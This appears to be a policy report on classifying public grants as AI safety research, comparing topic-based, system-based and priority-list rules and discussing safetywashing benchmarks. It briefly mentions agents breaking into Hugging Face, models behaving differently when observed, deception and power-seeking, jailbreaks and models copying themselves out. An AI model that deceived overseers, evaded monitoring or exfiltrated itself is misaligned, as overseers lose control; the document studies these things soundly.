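| Labor and social effects | A Responsible AI UK publication on who faces greater risks when AI enters the workplace | It helps governments prepare for disruption on a large scale. |
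| Governance of frontier developers | A Responsible AI UK post from September 2026 on the assessment of frontier AI | It leads to audits or restrictions that stop dangerous systems. |

Only research on frontier developers is by definition about advanced AI. The other four kinds need a further step to connect them to advanced AI, and a grant abstract often shows whether the researchers plan to take that step.

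### Five grants from August 2026

The latest seed grants from TRAILS range from $40,000 to $160,000. Here is how each project would fare in a total for research on advanced-AI risk:

- Rebuilding trust after AI failures: leave it out. The researchers will use reports of real incidents to study why people react differently to the same failure, and whether explanations suited to their values restore trust better than technical detail. The result could be useful to a company whether or not it had fixed the fault.
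- A certificate in responsible public health AI: leave it out. Students will help design four courses on using AI in public health. This may prevent harm in clinics, which is safety in the broad sense, but the courses don't train people to work on advanced AI.
- Reading trust through language: leave it out. The project will analyze survey answers for signs of confidence, uncertainty and concern. Measuring what people think of AI doesn't show whether they are right.
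- Safer autonomous drones: leave it out for now, and move it to the technical research. The engineers want models that interpret images and text to make faster, more reliable predictions in cities. This is robustness research, and it would need evidence that the methods also work on more capable agents.
- Helping local governments govern AI: leave it out. Researchers will study how officials in Maryland and Washington, D.C., put broad principles into practice. The guidance may improve how cities use AI, but cities have little control over how companies develop frontier models.

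All five projects could count in a broad total, though the case for including the two about trust is weak. None clearly belongs in the narrow total.

The previous round would have had a stronger claim to count as AI safety research. TRAILS (2025) announced seven projects, including a tool that lets outsiders audit large language models and a series of public events at which people look for flaws in them. Another project, meant to improve AI governance, looked at how industries with more experience of safety regulation divide responsibility among many organizations. All three are plausibly relevant to advanced AI. A funder that classified the whole institute based on either year's projects would have misclassified the other year's.

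### Could social harms add up to a catastrophe?

The most ambitious argument for including research on ethics, law and society is that ordinary social harms could combine into a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

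Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, criminals exploit insecure household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

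Suppose, for illustration, that a society faces one serious shock a year and has a 99.9% chance of recovering from each. Its chance of collapse over ten years is about 1%. Distrust and unemployment might not cause a collapse by themselves, but if together they reduce the chance of recovery to 99%, the ten-year risk rises to almost 10%.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges the objection that accumulating harms may be too complex to predict, but replies that this is a reason to monitor them and build simulations. Another objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic does show how quickly a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it's weak evidence that such a crisis could become irreversible.

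Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't justify including every ELSI grant in a safety total. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications. The hypothesis most strongly supports counting research on how harms interact, such as whether a loss of trust in official information would slow the response to a blackout. The case for counting a project on AI in live music would need a much longer chain of reasoning.

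### Preparing society for AI that gets misused

A more practical argument starts from the assumption that people will have access to very capable models whatever any one developer does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan conclude in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that aligning models can be only one of several defenses. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component today". They have an interest in this claim because they were announcing a new research organization that will work on resilience.

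It may also become less true. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. UK searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. A label that popular could soon cover as many unrelated things as "trustworthy AI" does.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US power, water and other essential services are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. Much of the remedy is engineering, such as backup controls that work without AI. But social scientists could study whether operators would still know how to use those controls after years of relying on AI, and lawyers could work out who has the authority to switch the AI off. Both projects would belong in a total for advanced-AI risk if the systems were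 advanced enough.

The same goes for research on frontier developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, engineers could look for better ways to contain them, but whether a company must report such an incident, who should pay for the damage and when a regulator may halt a test are legal questions. The answers affect how much a company spends on prevention. ETO leaves out most policy research because it works through incentives. That is a poor reason to exclude it from a total for advanced-AI risk, because companies' incentives are a large part of the problem.

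Public funding matters here because companies do little research on what happens after release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. These areas also include copyright, which has little to do with catastrophe. The figures come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, so they probably miss some papers.

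### Trust can rise while safety stays the same

The main argument against inclusion is that much ELSI research aims to get people to accept AI. UKRI says that BRAID supports technologies that "the public can trust" and "businesses will adopt". RAi UK describes its mission as supporting the adoption of responsible AI. The director of TRAILS said people should see what they care about reflected in AI because if they don't trust it, "they won't want to use it". Critics of the genome program similarly complained that ELSI researchers had no choice but to manufacture public acceptance.

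More trust can make an unsafe system more dangerous. Suppose an AI agent proposes a harmful action once in every 1,000 tasks, and a person who checks its work always notices. If people skip the check 60% of the time, the agent carries out 0.6 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks. If a reassuring explanation leads them to skip it 90% of the time, the same agent carries out 0.9, which is 50% more.

A study of trust could reduce that harm if it helped people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. The researchers would have to show participants both kinds and check whether they came to trust the reliable systems more and the unreliable ones less. A study that reports only an average rise in trust shouldn't count as safety research, even in the broad sense.

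### A separate line in the budget

A government could report ELSI research on its own line, next to technical safety research, and state how much of it concerns advanced AI. Readers could then include the whole line if they think social harms could add up to a catastrophe, or only the part on advanced AI if they doubt it. For the UK, this would show the £46.9 million without suggesting that it all pays for making frontier models safer. Projects like the drone grant would go on the technical line, whatever their funding program is called.

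NHGRI already reports its spending this way, and its figures show a possible drawback of setting a minimum share. The law requires at least 5% for ELSI, and from 2018 to 2021 the institute spent between 5.1% and 5.4%, according to Dolan and colleagues, so in practice the minimum was also close to a maximum. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the advisory group after Andrews resigned, thought the split was absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?" Neither 5% nor 50% came from an estimate of how much research the problem needed. A government that adopts a separate line for AI would do better to publish the amount each year without fixing the share.

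## Should the system studied, rather than the topic, decide?

Fairness, privacy, robustness and explanation each include some research on advanced AI and a lot that has little to do with it. A funder could classify a grant by the kind of AI system the researchers study instead of by topic. Under this rule, a grant counts as research on advanced-AI risk if the researchers study frontier or general-purpose systems, or models built to stand in for them. The rule would include a fairness project on frontier chatbots but not a robustness project on X-ray software.

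### One word for very different systems

The rule is attractive mainly because researchers use the same words for very different systems. AIIRA, an agricultural AI institute at Iowa State University, describes its systems for recognizing crop pests as "robust and versatile tools". The abstract of *Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World*, an NSF-funded project, describes a sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A third project, also funded by NSF, studies robustness in language models and autonomous agents. A count by topic would put all three under robustness.

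A program's name doesn't indicate which kind of system its projects study. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program gave $800,000 to a University of Illinois project on monitoring and certifying foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many uses (Adams 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*). It also funded Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, which deals with systems such as autonomous vehicles and industrial robots. Only the Illinois project counts as AI safety research under the object-of-study rule, which is close to the Federation of American Scientists' advice to focus on foundation models.

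Applying the rule also takes less judgment than estimating how much a project reduces the risk of catastrophe. Two people reading the same abstract will usually agree whether it's about a chatbot or a car.

### Two programs built around general-purpose models

Schmidt Sciences, a private philanthropic funder, uses the words "trustworthy AI" for research on frontier models. Its money wouldn't appear in a government total, but its program shows what the label can mean when a funder chooses the system first. The 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, has three aims:

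- explain and forecast why frontier models learn goals that fail under pressure or in new conditions
- develop tests that predict how models behave in use, and methods that change what models learn and not just what they say
- find ways to oversee systems whose work people can't check themselves, and to reduce risks from interacting agents

Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones, with proposals due in May 2026. Some projects it has funded are on familiar trustworthy-AI topics. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists one on privacy risks in multi-agent systems, which a count that excluded privacy would omit. It also lists a project on whether reasoning models behave differently when observed.

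In 2025, the European Commission similarly offered public money for ways to test general-purpose AI models for "reliability, fairness, and alignment with human values". Its call for proposals, listed on CORDIS as *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, also covers forecasting new capabilities and assessing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The Commission wants the results to help its AI Office enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

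The call had a budget of €7 million. Ideal-ist's page on the call lists 28 proposals, of which 20 passed the quality threshold and two were selected. Those 20 requested €75.2 million in total, so Europe had many more researchers ready to do this work than the call could fund.

### Four grant abstracts

**MED-XAI**, an EU-funded fellowship more typical of trustworthy-AI grants, should be left out. The researcher will combine several explanation methods in a tool that helps diagnose pulmonary hypertension, a disease of the blood vessels in the lungs, from medical images. CORDIS gives the purpose as "making AI results easier for doctors to understand and trust". The grant would count by topic, as explainable AI, but the system it studies diagnoses a single disease, and nothing in that task would lead the system to conceal information from the doctor.

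NSF's grant on language models and agents should count as AI safety research, whether judged by its topic or by the systems it studies. The award of up to $508,000 runs until July 2030. The researchers will look for ways to fine-tune foundation models without making them less reliable on other tasks, defend language models against jailbreaks, and study agents made up of several subsystems. For these agents, they plan to find the "weakest links" and enforce rules about which subsystems may trust which others.

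**OpenTrustLLM should count.** NSF is paying $300,000 to turn an existing platform for testing language models into an open-source project with its own governing committee. The tests cover robustness, privacy and safety, and work on both proprietary and open models. The system studied is clearly a general-purpose model, even though much of the work is software maintenance and community building.

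**TrustLLM counts under this rule** because it builds large language models. The EU project aims to develop the "most powerful and trustworthy European LLMs to date", according to CORDIS, starting with Germanic languages. But its main objective is a better European product, so a count by topic would probably put it under new AI capabilities.

Other abstracts are harder to place. USDA's *Bridging Global Knowledge and Local Needs through AI* describes an app and a chatbot that identify crop pests from farmers' photos. The chatbot may well run on a general-purpose model, but the researchers are using the model to help farmers, not studying how it behaves. The term "foundation model" can also mislead. TURING, one of the EU projects HaDEA presents as trustworthy AI, builds multimodal foundation models of physical systems such as turbulence and ocean currents. These models can adapt to new tasks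 in physics, but they aren't general-purpose in the relevant sense.

### Research that studies no AI system

Theory is hard to classify under this rule because a theorem may apply to all neural networks or to none in actual use. NSF's *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks* is a $180,000 project to develop a statistical framework for making models robust to small, deliberate changes in their inputs. A strict reading of the rule would exclude it unless the researchers applied the framework to a general-purpose model.

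A better approach is to check whether the theory's assumptions hold for language models. A theorem that assumes a fixed limit on how far an attacker can change each pixel fits image classifiers, but not jailbreaks, which can use any text. If all of a theorem's assumptions hold for language models, the grant has a good claim to count as AI safety research, even if the researchers never run a language model.

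The rule is also hard to apply to research on the hardware and institutions around AI. A chip that lets rival governments verify a treaty on AI training isn't an AI model, and neither is a company that may have to pay for damage its AI agents cause, but both are closely connected to advanced AI. Unless the rule also covers them, it would exclude some of the most useful privacy and legal research.

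### Can small models stand in for frontier models?

Academics often can't study frontier models directly. Schmidt Sciences notes that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. It offers grant holders computing power and credits for using companies' models. Credits let researchers send prompts and read the answers, but research on a model's internals or training usually requires an open model, which is often much smaller.

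Small models can also be useful test beds. Researchers can train one to misbehave in a known way and then check whether a method detects or corrects the problem, as with the 56 models in AuditBench. But the results may not hold for larger models.

The best recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten included deception and power seeking, but also social bias and privacy violations, which are traditional trustworthy-AI topics. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method, training the model for about 30 minutes and checking its score.

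For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from being honest in 40% of cases to 88% would close 0.48/0.60, or 80%, of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scores well only if it improves on all of them. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, and making no progress on one gives zero. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, 60% for social bias and 26% for sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

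The methods did transfer to somewhat larger models. Chen and colleagues applied a leading method for each problem to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and tested it on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held, sometimes even when the larger model came from a different developer. But the largest model in this test had only 14 billion parameters.

For bigger models, the researchers started new searches instead of reusing the methods they had found. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the measured safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is good evidence that AI agents can do such research on a production-grade model, but it doesn't show that a fix found on a 2-billion-parameter model would work on a production-grade one. The current version of the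 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), also acknowledges that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that did test a small-model method on a production model. AI agents looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model using a much weaker model as its teacher. Their best method recovered 97% of the performance otherwise lost by using the weak teacher, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But when Anthropic tried the agents' most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no statistically significant improvement. This shows that impressive results on a small model can disappear on a large one, but it is weak evidence against transfer in general because the company tried only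 one method and used a simple way of scoring it.

A funder could count work on small models as AI safety research if the researchers explain which behavior of larger models their small models are meant to reproduce, and plan to test the result on at least one much larger model. The funder may have to pay for that test, since few universities could afford it.

### What happens when the frontier moves?

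The best language models of 2022 are now far behind the frontier. Suppose a government spent $10 million a year from 2022 to 2026 on studying the best language models of the time. A count at the end of 2026 that included only grants for studying models from the last two years would total $20 million instead of $50 million, even though annual funding had not fallen.

For a record of spending, it makes more sense to classify each grant by the frontier on the day of the award and not reclassify it later. Someone who wants to know which research helps with today's models would need to reassess older grants. A 2022 project on why language models invent facts may still be useful, but one on the quirks of a particular chatbot probably isn't. The same problem will arise with current grants, since NSF's award on language models and agents runs until 2030. Schmidt Sciences tries to avoid it by asking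 for approaches "resistant to obsolescence".

Counting every general-purpose model, however old, would make reclassification unnecessary. But it would make the rule much looser, because even a small, outdated chatbot is general-purpose.

### Better products aren't necessarily safer

The most serious problem with the object-of-study rule is that it would count plenty of research that aims only to make general-purpose models more useful. The EU's 2025 call on assessing the capabilities and risks of such models had a budget of €7 million. Its €30 million sister call was, according to Ideal-ist, for models with "enhanced capabilities", including formal reasoning and long-term planning. The rule would count all €37 million as safety research, even though better long-term planning could make an agent harder to control.

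Later projects could distort the total further. In February 2026, the Commission launched a competition to train a European frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). No system could be more relevant, but the competition's stated aim is to advance European AI and make Europe less dependent on others.

A combined rule would solve this by requiring both a relevant object of study and a stated way the work would reduce severe risk. Schmidt Sciences already applies a similar test when it chooses grants, asking whether there is a plausible argument that a project will "meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems". The table compares the three approaches, using ETO's definition for the count by topic.

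| Grant or call | By topic | By system | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MED-XAI | Yes | No | No |
| NSF grant on language models and agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenTrustLLM | Yes | Yes | Not as described |
| TrustLLM | No | Yes | No |
| EU call on assessing general-purpose AI | Yes | Yes | Depends on the project |
| EU call on more capable general-purpose AI | No | Yes | No |

The NSF grant passes because defenses against jailbreaks can prevent misuse, and limits on trust between subsystems can stop one compromised part from taking over an agent. The abstract doesn't mention catastrophe, so a very literal reader might still reject it. OpenTrustLLM fails because its abstract describes promoting confidence and making applications more dependable, but not how the tests would prevent severe harm. It could pass if the platform also tested for dangerous capabilities and somebody used the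 results to decide whether to release a model. The EU assessment call can't be judged until its individual projects are known, since applicants could choose to work only on capabilities with economic benefits.

The combined rule is weak because an applicant can state a route in one sentence, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection about two teams with the same experiment applies here too. Funders can make the rule harder to game by asking for evidence as well as a statement. Schmidt Sciences warns applicants that it often turns down benchmark proposals that lack a credible argument that the benchmark measures the right thing, and proposals that don't make clear what people would learn if the project failed. An applicant who claims that a jailbreak defense reduces the risk of weapons misuse, for example, could name the model it has to protect and the attacks it has to stop.

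The combined rule would still miss research on narrow systems that later turns out to help with advanced AI. The Princeton supervisor for robots fails the test today because the system studied is a robot. A later project that adapted it for software agents would pass, but the original grant would stay out of the total unless the funder reclassified it.

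## Do expert lists of research priorities settle the matter?

A funder that asks how a project would reduce severe risk relies heavily on what applicants write about their own work. It could instead count any grant whose aim appears on a list of research priorities that many experts accept. Nobody would have to argue again about whether interpretability, for example, is relevant to loss of control. Totals from different countries would also be easier to compare if everyone used the same list.

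### The Singapore Consensus

An obvious candidate is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It came out of a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and several government safety institutes. A committee of eight, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a draft, which went through several rounds of comments. It divides research into three areas:

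- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe a system's harms are.
- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it that way and verifying the result.
- **Control:** monitoring systems after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong.

The paper covers technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and excludes research on policy. This scope is narrower than the introduction's use of "safe" to mean "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", which seems to include trustworthy-AI programs.

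A newer edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed in July 2026 and drew on a meeting in May with participants from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunctions show prevention alone isn't enough. It also explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which would rule out many of NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards.

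Officials helped write both editions, but this doesn't mean their governments accepted the list. Contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals, and their views don't necessarily reflect their employers'.

### Lists of risks

Governments were more formally involved in the *International AI Safety Report* 2026, since more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on it. Bengio and colleagues limit the report to general-purpose AI and to "emerging risks", which they define as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include malicious use, malfunctions such as loss of control, and systemic effects on jobs and human autonomy.

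The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio explains that the frontier is where uncertainty is high and careful analysis is especially valuable, and that a narrower report complements other efforts, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. So the report left bias out because of a division of labor, not because it found research on bias irrelevant to advanced AI. A funder who cited the omission as expert opinion against fairness grants would be misreading the report.

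UK AISI, a government body, published its own list, *Our Research Agenda*, on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). Three months earlier, the government had announced that it would replace "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists priorities that include cyberattacks, human control of AI, societal disruption and AI's influence on people's opinions. The institute also wants more technical work on safeguards, alignment and control.

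Like the *International AI Safety Report*, this agenda starts from dangers. Someone still has to decide which research would reduce them, and a project's connection to those dangers can be hard to see in its grant abstract. UK AISI's alignment team, for example, expects to turn many gaps in current safety methods into well-defined problems within existing academic fields. A researcher could get a grant to solve one of those problems without mentioning human control of AI in the abstract.

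### A survey that ranked research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people and got usable answers from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose familiar categories and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 on two questions:

- **Importance:** would solving the area's main problems significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage?
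- **Tractability:** would an extra $10 million over two years lead to significant, measurable progress?

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Research on predicting which abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, and tests for deception and related abilities came third.

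Each score comes from very few people. Only three rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area's score would have been 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.4, and it would have ranked sixth. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

The survey also includes a shortlist of 15 areas that supposedly averaged at least 4 on both questions. Two of the 15 averaged below 4 on tractability, and two areas that meet the standard are missing. One of the missing areas is pluralistic value alignment, which means getting AI to accommodate people with different values. It is close to some of the ethics research in trustworthy-AI programs, so a funder who relied on the shortlist would reject work that meets the survey's own standard.

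### Where the components appear

The table shows which components of trustworthy AI appear in the three lists organized by research topic. "Named" means a list has an entry for the component, and "partly" means the list covers only some of the component or mentions it in passing.

| Component | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Named: "Robustness" | Named: "Adversarial Robustness" | Named: defenses against jailbreaks rank 51st of 76 |
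| Security | Named: "Adversarial robustness testing (security)" | Named: defenses against "prompt injection" | Named: "Weight security and key management" ranks 31st |
| Safety engineering | Partly: "System safety assessment", mainly for general-purpose AI | Partly: the same entry, with self-driving cars "out of scope" | Partly: "Formal verification of AI systems" ranks 54th; robotics has no rank |
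| Explainable AI | Named: "Explainability" | Partly: "chain-of-thought faithfulness and legibility" | Named: "Explainability" ranks 40th |
| Fairness | Partly: "inequality" is one of the impacts to study | Partly: the same mention | Named: six areas, none with a rank |
| Privacy | Partly: "privacy" is one of the impacts to study | Partly: chip-based checks that "preserve privacy" | Named: five areas, none with a rank |
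| Ethics, law and society | Partly: "Ethical and legal alignment" | Partly: "Pluralistic and legal alignment" | Partly: "Ethics" has no rank; managing conflicts between values ranks 10th |

None of the 21 cells is "absent". Anyone who wanted to count a trustworthy-AI grant as safety research could find a passage that supports doing so, so matching topics does little to reduce the total.

The Singapore lists exclude grants mostly through their scope. MED-XAI, the EU fellowship on medical diagnosis, matches the "Explainability" entry from 2025 but doesn't study general-purpose AI. A funder who rejected it for that reason would in effect be applying the object-of-study rule.

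A missing rank in the survey also doesn't mean that experts gave an area a low score. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because two or fewer people had rated them on one of the questions. These included every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability.

Some privacy techniques ranked under another heading. Confidential computing, which includes secure enclaves, came 23rd as a form of hardware security. It scored 4.57 for importance, higher than most areas in the top 15. A funder who looked only under "Privacy" would miss it.

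### Who writes the lists

Of the 43 survey respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and 7% in public policy or governance. O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations fairly evenly across the categories, but the replies were much less even. They acknowledge that this mix may underrepresent views on privacy and fairness.

The priorities from the Singapore meetings probably also depended on who took part. The 2026 edition lists seven people from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, among its committee members, staff and contributors. But it also lists people from Partnership on AI and Humane Intelligence, which work on a wider range of harms. A meeting with more specialists in discrimination law would probably have given fairness more than a passing mention.

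The organizers' request can matter as much as their choice of experts. Jaan Tallinn, one of the experts behind the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI, also contributed to the 2026 Singapore list. He needn't have changed his mind about fairness and privacy in between, because the European group set out what any AI system should be like, while the Singapore meeting looked for urgent research on general-purpose AI.

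The lists aren't independent, so finding a topic on four of them may be little better evidence that it counts as AI safety research than finding it on two. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sat on the committees for both Singapore editions. Stephen Casper helped to write all three documents. The 2025 Singapore list drew on UK AISI's priorities and on a 2024 review of safety problems in language models, and O'Brien and colleagues took many of their categories from the same review.

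### Broad entries and old grants

Both Singapore editions call for field studies of AI's effects on areas such as education, polarization, mental health and inequality. A study of whether chatbots help children with their homework would match "education", although it has no obvious connection to severe harm. The 2026 edition also lists "improving AI literacy" under societal resilience. That phrase, read generously, could cover the TRAILS courses on AI in public health.

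The lists are this broad partly because the organizers of the 2025 edition tried to include the topics that participants suggested, and a hundred people can more easily agree to add an entry than to remove one. The 2026 edition reports broad agreement on priorities but acknowledges that contributors disagree about how to rank them. The contributors therefore agree more about which topics belong on the list than about which should be funded first.

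A funder can avoid some false matches by comparing a grant with the problem an entry describes rather than its title. The 2026 entry on adversarial robustness is about people who get past a model's safeguards. A grant on classifiers that cope with noisy training labels would not match it, even though the word "robustness" appears in both.

Old grants are also hard to classify because the lists change. The 2025 list has a separate entry for explainability, which covers feature attribution, but the 2026 list doesn't. A 2024 grant for feature attribution in language models would clearly match the first list and barely match the second, even though the research is the same. A funder could solve this for new grants by using the edition in force on the award date. But NSF made its last Fairness in AI awards and its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards before either edition existed, so the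 funder would have to judge them by a list written later.

The survey is even less suited to classifying past spending, because half of its score depends on what the next $10 million would achieve. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers got 4.00 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 58th, well below explainability. Few topics belong more clearly in a total for spending on advanced-AI risk, but a cutoff at the top 40 would exclude it and keep explainability. A funder using the survey to decide what counts would do better to use only the importance scores, since tractability is relevant to decisions about new money.

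### Agreement about quality

A grant can also match a listed topic and still produce nothing useful, because a list can include a topic before anyone knows whether research on it works. The 2026 Singapore edition includes mechanistic interpretability but calls it unclear "how much unique, practical value" its techniques offer. It also includes methods for proving that a system is safe, but notes that they aren't yet practical for frontier models.

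Funders could ask experts to judge the quality of each project as well as its topic. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, give some idea of how reliable those judgments would be. They used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with expert labels showing which proposal in each pair was better. They estimated that humans would match the labels 77% of the time. Since guessing would match half of them, this is slightly more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement:

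(0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

The best AI model they tested matched 60% of the labels, or a fifth of the way.

Deciding whether a proposal is about safety is easier than choosing the better of two safety proposals, so experts would probably agree more often about which grants to count. But a typical reviewer would disagree with the labels on about 23 of 100 pairs of proposals, which is a reason not to give each grant a precise weight based on one reviewer's judgment.

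Several reviewers would do better. If three people each matched the labels 77% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would match them about 87% of the time:

0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.87

Reviewers who trained in the same field and read the same priority lists tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. A funder would gain more by choosing reviewers from different backgrounds than by adding a fourth reviewer from the same background.

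## Should research that also tracks general ability be discounted?

Reviewers who agree that a project is about safety can still overlook that ordinary development would have produced the same improvement. More capable models make fewer mistakes of many kinds, so a safety score can rise without anyone doing safety research. Some researchers therefore want safety work to aim for differential progress, which means improving safety by more than ordinary development would.

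*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that greater intelligence can help or harm safety. A model that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it has the wrong goal. A safety score that rises with general ability is therefore weak evidence that overall risk has fallen. The paper uses the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in ability that is a side effect of safety research.

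Truthfulness, for example, requires a model to know the facts (accuracy), be suitably unsure when it might be wrong (calibration) and report what it believes (honesty). Developers work on accuracy anyway, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers concentrate on calibration and honesty. They have a similar worry about training models on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models.

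They want researchers to measure how each new method affects both safety and general ability. When they did this for anomaly detection (noticing inputs unlike the training data), they found that image models with better ordinary accuracy also tended to detect anomalies better. But some methods improved detection without improving accuracy much.

### How the test works

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned this idea into a test for safety benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare models. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. For language models, the test has four steps:

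1. Put the scores of *m* models on *b* ability benchmarks into a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that every benchmark is on the same scale.
3. Find the first principal component, *PC₁*. This is the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Each model's total, (B · PC₁)ᵢ, is its capabilities score.
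4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed.

Here is an invented example with five models, two ability tests and two safety tests. Higher safety scores are better.

| Model | Knowledge | Math | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
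|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | −1.9 | 30% | 80% |
| B | 45% | 30% | −0.7 | 42% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 20% | −0.5 | 38% | 70% |
| D | 75% | 40% | 1.2 | 55% | 40% |
| E | 80% | 50% | 1.9 | 61% | 50% |

Model D scores 0.95 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 0.71 above average in math. When there are only two ability tests and their scores rise together, both tests get the same weight, 1/√2 or about 0.71. D's capabilities score is therefore 0.71 × 0.95 + 0.71 × 0.71, or about 1.2.

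For *n* models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking swaps B and C but otherwise matches the capabilities ranking, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For resistance to flattery, Σd² is 36 and the correlation is −80%. In this example, more capable models are more truthful but give in to flattery more easily.

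The first principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' ability scores. Discussing *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the results, adamk suspected that a plain average of the scores would have led to much the same conclusions.

### Results from 2024

Ren and colleagues called a correlation low if it was below 40%. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table gives some of the results for chat models, most of which are now far behind the frontier. One of the areas, scalable oversight, is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably check on their own.

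| Area | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench | Good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
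| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes when information is missing | −37.3% |
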